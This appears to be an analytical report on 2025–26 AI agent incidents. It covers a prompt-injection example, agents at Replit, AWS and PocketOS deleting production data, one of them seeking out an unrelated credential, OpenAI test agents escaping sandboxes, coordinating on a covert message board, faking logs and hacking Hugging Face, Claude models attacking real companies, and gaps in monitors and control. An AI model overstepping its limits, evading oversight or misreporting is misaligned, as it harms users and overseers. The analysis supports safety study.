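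The same paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched off the approval prompts, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information to help. These figures can't show how much auto-approval raises the risk, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm. They also cover a kind of damage that people tend to notice, since a missing file is easier to spot than a copied one.

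Subtle bugs often become visible only much later. They were the most common worry among 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of whom named bugs that pass review. Suppose such a bug takes 90 days to cause a visible failure, and a developer runs five sessions a day. After 50 sessions, only ten days have passed, so none of these bugs can have caused a failure yet, however many there are. After 750 sessions, 150 days have passed, and only bugs from the first 300 sessions have had time to cause one. When a failure does appear, somebody still has to trace it back to the agent, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

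## AI agents in business: security warnings, deleted databases and disputed causes

An agent can also do damage through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the agent will read and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Suppose a company's agent sorts support emails, and one email ends with a request to forward the customer list to an outside address. The model receives the company's instructions and the email as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. A permission prompt that asks an employee to approve the agent's action helps only if the employee reads it.

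Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has demonstrated many such attacks, applied Vaughan's normalization of deviance to AI in a December 2025 essay. Rehberger argued that vendors build products that act on a model's output as if it were reliable, although models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker supplies some of the text. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so vendors and customers drop their checks. In a passage quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), Rehberger says organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

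Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, had been worrying about something similar. He asked whether anyone would care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

Rehberger is right that a record without attacks deserves less trust than a record without accidents. Accidents happen at some rate without anyone intending them, so a long run without one is evidence about that rate. Attacks happen when an attacker expects to profit. A criminal who finds an email that hijacks a popular agent can send it to thousands of companies the same day, and they could not have predicted this from the previous months without attacks.

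The scarcity of reported attacks is still some evidence about the risk, because criminals would presumably have hijacked more agents if it were easy and lucrative. They may have held back because companies had limited what their agents could do, or because ordinary phishing was still less work. Only the limits would keep protecting a company once criminals became interested in hijacking agents. Rehberger's essay doesn't establish how many companies were protected by limits and how many only by criminals' lack of interest.

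### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance with help from one of Binance's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korean hackers and that North Korea denied the accusation.

The preparations began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what the engineer and his colleagues worked on. In September, they offered a second engineer a job at a company that did not exist and had him download a test assignment containing malware, which his computer's security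 software missed.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the rest of the attack, based on Binance's own report. On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool through the second engineer's computer to take over two more employees' computers. One of these employees was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token (a stored credential) for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and within minutes they were receiving money from several of Binance's internet-connected wallets.

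The loss was on the scale Willison had in mind, but the mechanism was different, as far as anyone outside Binance can tell. Muncaster describes attackers who controlled an employee's computer and used the AI tool from there, which is different from fooling an agent with planted text. If the AI tool gave them access that the engineer's own account did not, the theft supports Rehberger's broader complaint about how much companies trust these systems, but it provides little evidence about prompt injection.

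Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new part of the hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and says, "None of it required a model." Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI makes hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), though in that remark he did not identify a step that depended on AI. Both claims can be true, because attackers may use AI to do faster what they could have done without it.

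The first engineer in the Binance hack was trying to install an AI coding tool when malware arrived through a malicious advertisement, but an advertisement for any other program would have worked as well. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* (Landymore, 2026) therefore goes too far when its headline blames "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write software from plain-language requests.

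Binance also said that it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year. That count leaves out any attacks Binance missed, so it doesn't show what share it detected. Binance's response to the June infection must have looked like a success too, because the company caught it quickly and responded sensibly, but the attackers kept what they had learned.

Segal also notes that an employee who suspects a coding test was malicious cannot report it without admitting that they used a company laptop to interview for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports, which would take almost no effort.

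### Three accidents without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself and questioned the agent, which replied that it had panicked. He published the exchange on X, where it spread widely. The agent's reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action regardless of the actual cause. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he later restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility, saying that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit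 started separating development databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

The second accident happened at Amazon in mid-December 2025, when engineers at its cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the agent had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours.

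Amazon wrote an internal postmortem on the outage, but the public learned of Kiro's role only when the *Financial Times* reported it in February 2026. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one region, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said the company generally treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

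AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and trained its staff. Peer review is a reasonable remedy for a careless engineer or a careless agent, so we can infer little from it about which one Amazon really blamed. It is therefore compatible with the claim of simple user error, although The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* suggests that AWS's response fits poorly with that claim.

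Employees also told the newspaper about an earlier disruption involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first responded that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later said publicly that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". These statements could both be true if only employees noticed the disruption, but an outsider would not know whether to count one AWS outage or two.

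The third company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. It searched for a credential and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. The token gave full access to Railway's controls, and the volume had the same name in staging and in production. The agent deleted the production database and its backup.

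This took nine seconds. Crane was watching, but he realized what had happened only when his phone filled with messages about failing systems. His customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and thirty hours later he was still restoring their service. Crane blamed the agent for tracking down the token, and Railway for accepting the command without asking for confirmation or keeping environments separate. He had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration and said he was using the setup vendors recommend. Railway, Cursor and Anthropic might divide the blame differently. Crane has since concluded more generally that security procedures designed for people are not ready for software that makes decisions in a split second.

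Lemkin and Crane could easily tell that something was wrong because an app stops working without its database. They were also free to publicize what happened because they owned the data and had large audiences, whereas Amazon's employees had to go to a newspaper. Public cases therefore overrepresent obvious failures at small companies with founders who speak publicly.

### When an agent's failure becomes an access error

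Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage may well be accurate, since the agent could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions. But the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen a less drastic repair. Both conditions were necessary, yet a reviewer whose form has a single box for the cause has to pick one.

Companies have good reasons to name permissions as the cause of an incident. Permissions are easy to correct, and correcting them protects against people as well as agents. Naming them is also more convenient for a company that sells the agent. An incident report on PocketOS with room for only one cause could list "over-broad token", which would be true but would omit that the agent went looking for one.

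How reviewers classify an outage matters when people later use the count of agent failures to decide how much autonomy agents should have. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 damaging outages in a year, and reviewers file 15 as access errors and five as agent failures. The next year the agents do more work and cause 40 outages, of which reviewers file 37 as access errors. The official count of agent failures has fallen from five to three, while outages have doubled. Reviewers recorded every outage, but they put most of them in a record that nobody consults when deciding about agents. For that decision, the reporting rate was 25% in the first year and 7.5% in the second.

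Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This would be reassuring if Amazon had compared production changes made by agents with similar changes made by people under the same permissions. If it counted events filed under AI error, the result would mostly reflect how it files them. The statement that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool" doesn't address how likely the issue is with each tool. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but may have been far less likely to choose to do so.

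A dispute in March 2026 shows how much the definition can change the count. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week, including a six-hour one that kept customers from checking out. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed among the contributing factors "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

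Amazon disputed the briefing note's description. According to Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*, the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed incorrect advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, then, there was one AI incident if bad advice counts, and none if only AI-written code does. The briefing note suggests a higher number.

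Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon responded by requiring a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon called the meeting a regular weekly review. The later warning by Amazon's Brandwine about constant approvals could apply here if most changes are AI-assisted and nearly all are fine, although a senior engineer reviewing a finished change has more information than a developer approving one command after another.

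A better log would record every event in which an agent took the damaging action, whatever else went wrong, and let reviewers mark several causes. This would include some accidents that a person could just as easily have caused. Reviewers can set those aside later, whereas an agent failure filed as a permissions problem is hard to find again.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys seem to avoid relying on how individual companies label incidents, and the percentages are high. In May 2025, SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, published a survey of 353 IT professionals. Of these, 80% said their company's AI agents had taken unintended actions, and 39% said agents had accessed systems without authorization. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, September 2026) gives another high figure, apparently from Dataiku, which sells software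 for building and managing AI. Those firms said a rogue agent had affected their business or their customers.

The two surveys don't show that agents improved in the time between them, because an unintended action can be trivial and harm nobody, while the British question required some effect on the business. Whether an agent has "gone rogue" is also a matter of opinion. Crane would surely say that the agent at PocketOS had, but Amazon, going by its public statements, would have to say that Kiro had not. Both surveys' sponsors sell products to companies that worry about their agents, so they have a reason to prefer broad definitions, though that doesn't make the answers false.

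Even a neutral survey with a strict definition would not give an incident rate, because it counts firms and not sessions. If an agent causes an incident with probability p per session, and a firm runs n independent sessions, the chance that the firm has had at least one incident is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose every firm notices all its AI agent incidents, and a survey finds that exactly half of firms have had at least one. If each firm ran 1,000 sessions, the rate is about one incident in 1,400 sessions. If each ran 100,000, it is about one in 144,000. The same survey result is therefore consistent with two agents whose incident rates differ a hundredfold. A firm that had one incident would also give the same answer as a firm that had fifty.

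The percentage of firms that have had an incident can rise just because firms use agents more. If incidents occur at a constant rate of one per 10,000 sessions, about 10% of firms running 1,000 sessions a year will have an incident that year, compared with about 63% of firms running 10,000. A newspaper could report that increase as a wave of rogue agents, even though the agents were the same.

As in the British breaches survey, firms that monitor less may also report less, and the person filling in the questionnaire may not know about an accident in another department. The surveys may therefore count trivial events while missing serious ones, so their percentages could be too high or too low. They do show that many companies have noticed their agents doing something unwanted.

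### Did companies pull back?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists the cases, including the intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, and urges companies to plan how to contain their own agents. If Willison was right that people act only after a scandal, we would expect companies to have started removing agents' permissions that autumn.

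Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), published on 13 September, reports that companies are restricting what agents can do, which systems they can reach and when people must step in. It cites a survey of 500 large companies by the IT services company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Nearly 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, 16% had deployed agents across the whole company, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

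However, Infosys and HfS published the survey "earlier this year", and a single survey cannot show a change. The companies may have been cautious all along. Some may have lacked the data or the organization to use agents for harder tasks, a reason the survey also gives. Agents may also have broad access even at companies that are uncomfortable with it. Crane did not want his agent to delete the production database, but a token in a forgotten file allowed it to.

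Much of the other evidence in the article is advice to customers from executives at technology and security companies. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI, for example, recommends using several specialized agents with narrow access instead of one that can reach everything. This would limit the damage from a wrong decision, as long as a narrow agent can't find somebody else's credentials.

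That August, by contrast, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, letting the agent do more without a person's approval.

The strongest evidence that companies tightened controls comes from those that had suffered a loss themselves. AWS added peer review after the Kiro outage, and Binance rebuilt its AI tool and that tool's access controls after the theft. Each company restricted what had just failed. Finding out whether companies also learn from accidents at other companies, as airlines do, would require surveying the same firms before and after a widely reported failure about which actions their agents may take without approval.

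## OpenAI and Hugging Face: the warnings that did not stop the tests

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's internal training and test runs broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards of its commercial products for these runs. Its staff had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized behaviour about six weeks before the break-in, and noticed more twice after that. They investigated, fixed part of the problem and let the tests continue.

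The break-in began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI turned off its usual blocks on hacking to find out the most a model could do. It relied instead on sandboxes to keep agents away from other systems and the open internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be highly persistent.

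### From the first sighting to the restart

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file asked other agents for it by leaving a note in an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission.

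Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw that agents had internet access they should not have had. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI mentions this observation but no decision that followed from it.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to an unusual scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to this decision.

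The service went down late on 4 July because agents were using it so heavily. Agents had gained administrator rights over it the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, when they discovered an unauthorized account and other signs that agents had taken control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the service. They reported the weakness to the software's maker on 6 July, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

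The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board.

### The break-in and the week after it

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

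Hugging Face had a better chance of noticing the attack, but it also lost time. Its security software connected the first signs but "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the oncall team". *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) quotes this admission from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, which may have made the missed call more damaging. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents ran on.

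According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd use of credentials inside its network. Responders had no reason yet to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside site, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. According to Willison (2026), who built a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August, Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

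OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this publicly on 21 July. It also blocked ExploitGym from running at all. Nine days had passed since agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server.

### Why the warnings looked settled

On 27 June the security tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced it to its source, but they did not recognize what they had found as an incident that called for stopping the run. OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have taken the network scan as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. That would not explain why agents were passing messages between separate runs or moving through OpenAI's network, which the responders also knew about, because neither was part of the assignment.

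On 5 July, the problem looked like a broken service with a security hole. Responders repaired the service and closed the hole, so they had good reason to think the problem was solved. But the fix addressed one route out of the sandbox and did not change the agents' habit of looking for routes. OpenAI's later timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July. Anyone who saw those entries could have taken them as proof that the repair had held, or as a sign that something was still trying to get out.

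The leaders handling the outage would probably have seen it differently if they had known what the team saw in May and the on-call staff learned in June. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it took knowledge from several specialist teams. A security engineer might see a compromised server to repair, while a researcher who studies whether models pursue the goals they were given might have worried more about the messages.

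OpenAI published its technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. In the report, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the post it writes that they "should have". It also concedes in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

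No outsider has checked this account of who knew what. Two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and published their findings. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation process and its planned remedies from their review, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, after the three earlier warnings. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

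OpenAI therefore had some freedom in how it described its own decisions. A company would generally rather say that its leaders were uninformed than that they knew and accepted the risk. But OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the advice of 27 June, the most embarrassing decision in the record, which makes the rest of its account more believable.

### What the missing safeguards would have caught

After the incident, OpenAI tested how well its product safeguards would have worked. In preliminary experiments, the automated reviewer from its coding agent Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its models have in its products. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

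Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each of those 700 had been 100 times less likely to take part, about seven would still have joined on average, and it took only one agent to find the credentials and share them. The number might have been lower than seven, because agents also drew each other in.

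OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It ran them on most of its internal coding agents and many large training runs, but not on the tests in this incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But by then OpenAI had studied the incident closely and tuned the monitoring for its retrospective reviews to the kinds of behaviour it had found. If the deployed monitors benefited from the same work, the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform against behaviour nobody has seen before.

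The earlier alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June. That one arrived two weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI's reason for switching off safeguards applies to some of them more than others. A filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI could have kept on a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm, because it doesn't limit what the model can do. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all training and testing where a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that was also involved in the break-in.

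The records of one training run that had helped produce the research model contained another warning. OpenAI found that as training went on, agents probed their surroundings more and shared data with each other without permission more often. In some cases, training rewarded them for this because it completed the task. A rising trend is hard to see in any single alert, and OpenAI plotted this one only after the break-in.

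### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before Challenger's launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe.

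Whether the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders that day attributed the alert to the hacking test, not to a mistake by the tool, and staff could still clear an alert for that reason under the rule. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must pass on to others, with a required response for each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. The responders had found both on 27 June, so a list like this would probably have helped more than the time limit.

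The plan also specifies who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it. Restart approval matters at least as much, because the break-in followed a restart. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July needed to know about the message board, and under the plan OpenAI will specify which teams must take part in the response. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given test at once and is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

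Frequent pauses delay work, so people will push to loosen the rules. If responders clear nearly every alert within half an hour, that rate alone won't show how carefully they looked, just as a high approval rate doesn't show how carefully users read permission prompts. OpenAI could find out by having people from another team re-examine a random sample of the cleared alerts.

For the time being, OpenAI was accepting considerable delays to strengthen its security. It had paused part of the training of its upcoming models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

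### Was it drift?

The sequence from May to July closely resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Agents left notes, reached the internet, took over a service and finally brought it down, and the tests continued. Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, argue that AI companies are prone to this kind of drift. The four causes they name are pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier successes, structural secrecy, and the weakening of independent oversight. In their view, one of these was the main cause of each past disaster, while AI companies face all four at once.

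They cite the Hugging Face incident under false assurance, as evidence that the concern "is no longer hypothetical". The incident may not belong there, because agents escaping from a sandbox is evidence that the danger was real, but not that earlier successes had made anyone at OpenAI careless. Structural secrecy has better support, because one team's observation in May apparently never reached the leaders who needed it in July. The limits on the METR and Redwood investigation also give some support to the point about oversight. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a service, which might have been because of pressure or because it trusted the repair.

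Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evidence can settle little, writing that "consistency is not proof". In November, Lemieux and Abouzeid, who study the year's AI incidents using theories from criminology, reached a similar conclusion as sceptics. They call normalization of deviance a hypothesis because a single episode at each organization cannot show that people repeatedly accepted the same thing, and they note that no public record of decisions is long enough to test it.

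A stronger reason to doubt that OpenAI's leaders drifted into accepting the danger between May and July is that people can get used to a danger only if they know about it. NASA's managers had known about the O-ring damage for years, whereas OpenAI's leaders, if its account is right, did not know about the message board. There are also no reports of anyone at OpenAI defending a decision by pointing out that earlier rule-breaking had done no harm. And on 5 July the responders took the service down and repaired it rather than accepting the problem.

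Here, Lemieux and Abouzeid prefer an older idea, the sociologist Barry Turner's "incubation period" before a disaster, in which warnings accumulate and nobody recognizes what they mean. By their count, it lasted seven weeks at OpenAI, from the first note on the board to the outage. The distinction affects the remedy, because telling staff about more unauthorized behaviour might have changed little if they had grown used to it, but could have changed a lot if they had only part of the information.

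Drift may still have happened over a longer period. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, as a long-standing problem found in all leading models. Researchers who see agents cheat every week have some reason to regard one more case as routine, much as shuttle engineers came to regard foam damage as a maintenance issue. OpenAI may also have grown comfortable running hacking tests without monitors because earlier ones had ended without visible trouble. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require knowing how many alerts from earlier hacking tests the on-call staff had received before 27 June and what they did about each. The decision was a habit if they had let dozens of those runs continue, and a single bad call if this was the first such alert.

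Barkett and colleagues suggest another test, which outsiders could carry out by comparing successive versions of a company's published safety policies. If the company is learning, the changes should follow new safety information, and if it is drifting, they should follow moves by competitors. OpenAI's new rules count as learning by this standard, but almost any organization tightens its rules after a public failure. The drug companies that became more careful after a serious error gradually relaxed again, so the version of the 30-minute rule in force after a year without a serious alert will be better evidence of whether the company is learning.

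### How the harm stayed small, and who noticed

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that people can manage AI as they have managed other technologies, find the episode somewhat reassuring. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say it supports their "continuity hypothesis" because the world learned about badly behaved agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they had done.

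The harm seems to have been limited. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. But nothing at Hugging Face or OpenAI forced the agents to use that setting. They were looking for ways to pass a test, and they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. The incident was also a near miss, because agents with the same access and a different task could have done far more damage.

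The agents were poor at hiding. Greenblatt describes some of them trying to alter logs and fake the output of commands, but the fakes in the transcripts were simple trials that were easy to spot. The agents were mostly trying to fool the software that scored them and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, so their clumsiness is weaker evidence about what agents could hide from a person if they tried.

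It is less clear how much the discovery depended on Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned activity in its own network, so it would have gone off even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. The investigation then turned up Hugging Face's credentials, and OpenAI would presumably have contacted the company about them. Hugging Face might then have found the break-in about a week after it happened.

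Hugging Face contributed speed and publicity. It had already done its own investigation, so it could confirm within a day that the two companies were investigating the same attack. It had also told the public about the break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part quickly, but the attack was already public by then, so we can't tell what OpenAI would have done if no one else had known. Hugging Face is an unusually well-equipped victim, with AI software that searches its security data for signs of attack, but even so, its first alert did not reach the right people.

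Other targets appear to have noticed less. Axios mentions two more accounts that the agents got into, one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and one to a user of a service that OpenAI did not name. Kapoor and Narayanan note that details of further cases emerged in early September, including OpenAI agents' use of an old wiki site to communicate. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, outside researchers at Transluce have traced similar probing of public websites back to March, two months before the first note on OpenAI's message board. OpenAI has since said it will need months to go through its logs.

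So the public learned about the bad behaviour while the harm was still small, but not early. We also know only about the cases somebody found, which are bound to include the clumsy ones. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to what can go wrong before a model's release. They think known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards mostly support this. But small early incidents help only if somebody acts on them. People at OpenAI had seen agents on the internet without permission in May, and the tests were still running in July.

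## Anthropic's search of its old transcripts: incidents found months later

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own stored transcripts for similar incidents. It started with cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems.

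In all six runs, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the evaluations, had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a company unrelated to the exercise and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

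### Months in storage

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026), a US congressman who wrote to Anthropic about the incidents, dates the research model's break-in to June, three to eight weeks before the search. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, far less than three months, although Anthropic, unlike Mandiant's clients, had a full transcript of what the intruder did.

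Anthropic tried to notify all three affected organizations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had detected the activity. Mythos 5 had uploaded its package to a public registry, whose security systems removed it within about an hour. But registries remove malware routinely, and nobody traced the package back to an AI evaluation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company's staff missed the incidents. They monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. If the sample had been a random 10% of runs, there would have been a 53% chance that it included none of the six runs with incidents. A reviewer who did get one would still have had to recognize a real attack in a test where the model's task was to carry out attacks.

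Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and Anthropic's account gives little reason to disagree. Anthropic searched its old transcripts because another company had published an embarrassing disclosure. Without that disclosure, Anthropic's record might well have shown no incidents for much longer.

### The incident that the July search missed

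In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had not covered. One contained a fourth incident, from about seven months earlier, in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A week before Anthropic disclosed this incident, Casar asked whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

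Anthropic had used an AI agent for the July search so that it could disclose quickly, and the agent missed this set of transcripts entirely. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped, because they included only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. A wrong belief about internet access had led to the incidents.

Hasty first searches often miss a lot. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that after a break-in at Hugging Face, the company's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by decoding the data the way the attacker had.

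Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to security, training runs, and agents started by other agents. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, covering seven runs in total, and no others of similar or worse severity.

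### Estimating how many incidents remain

Two overlapping searches can provide an estimate of what both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back, and later catches a second batch. If three quarters of the second batch carry marks, the biologist probably caught about three quarters of the lake's fish the first time. With a fish in the first catch, b in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

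N ≈ (a × b) / m

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and the wider search found four, including those three. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents are left to find.

This estimate is less reassuring than it looks. Whenever the second search finds everything the first one did, m equals a, and the formula returns b. If the wider search had found 40 incidents, including the original three, the estimate would have been 40. The formula estimates the wider search's detection rate as the share of the July incidents it found again, which was three out of three, or 100%. But with only three incidents to find again, a search that detects just 37% of incidents would still find all three about 5% of the time. If such a search found four incidents altogether, the true total would be around 11.

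Even that calculation depends on the searches being independent, which they weren't. Anthropic knew about all four incidents when it designed the wider search. If a trial version had missed one of them, somebody would presumably have fixed the search before relying on its results. Finding the four again shows the search worked on those cases, but it is little evidence of how well the search would find incidents nobody knew about.

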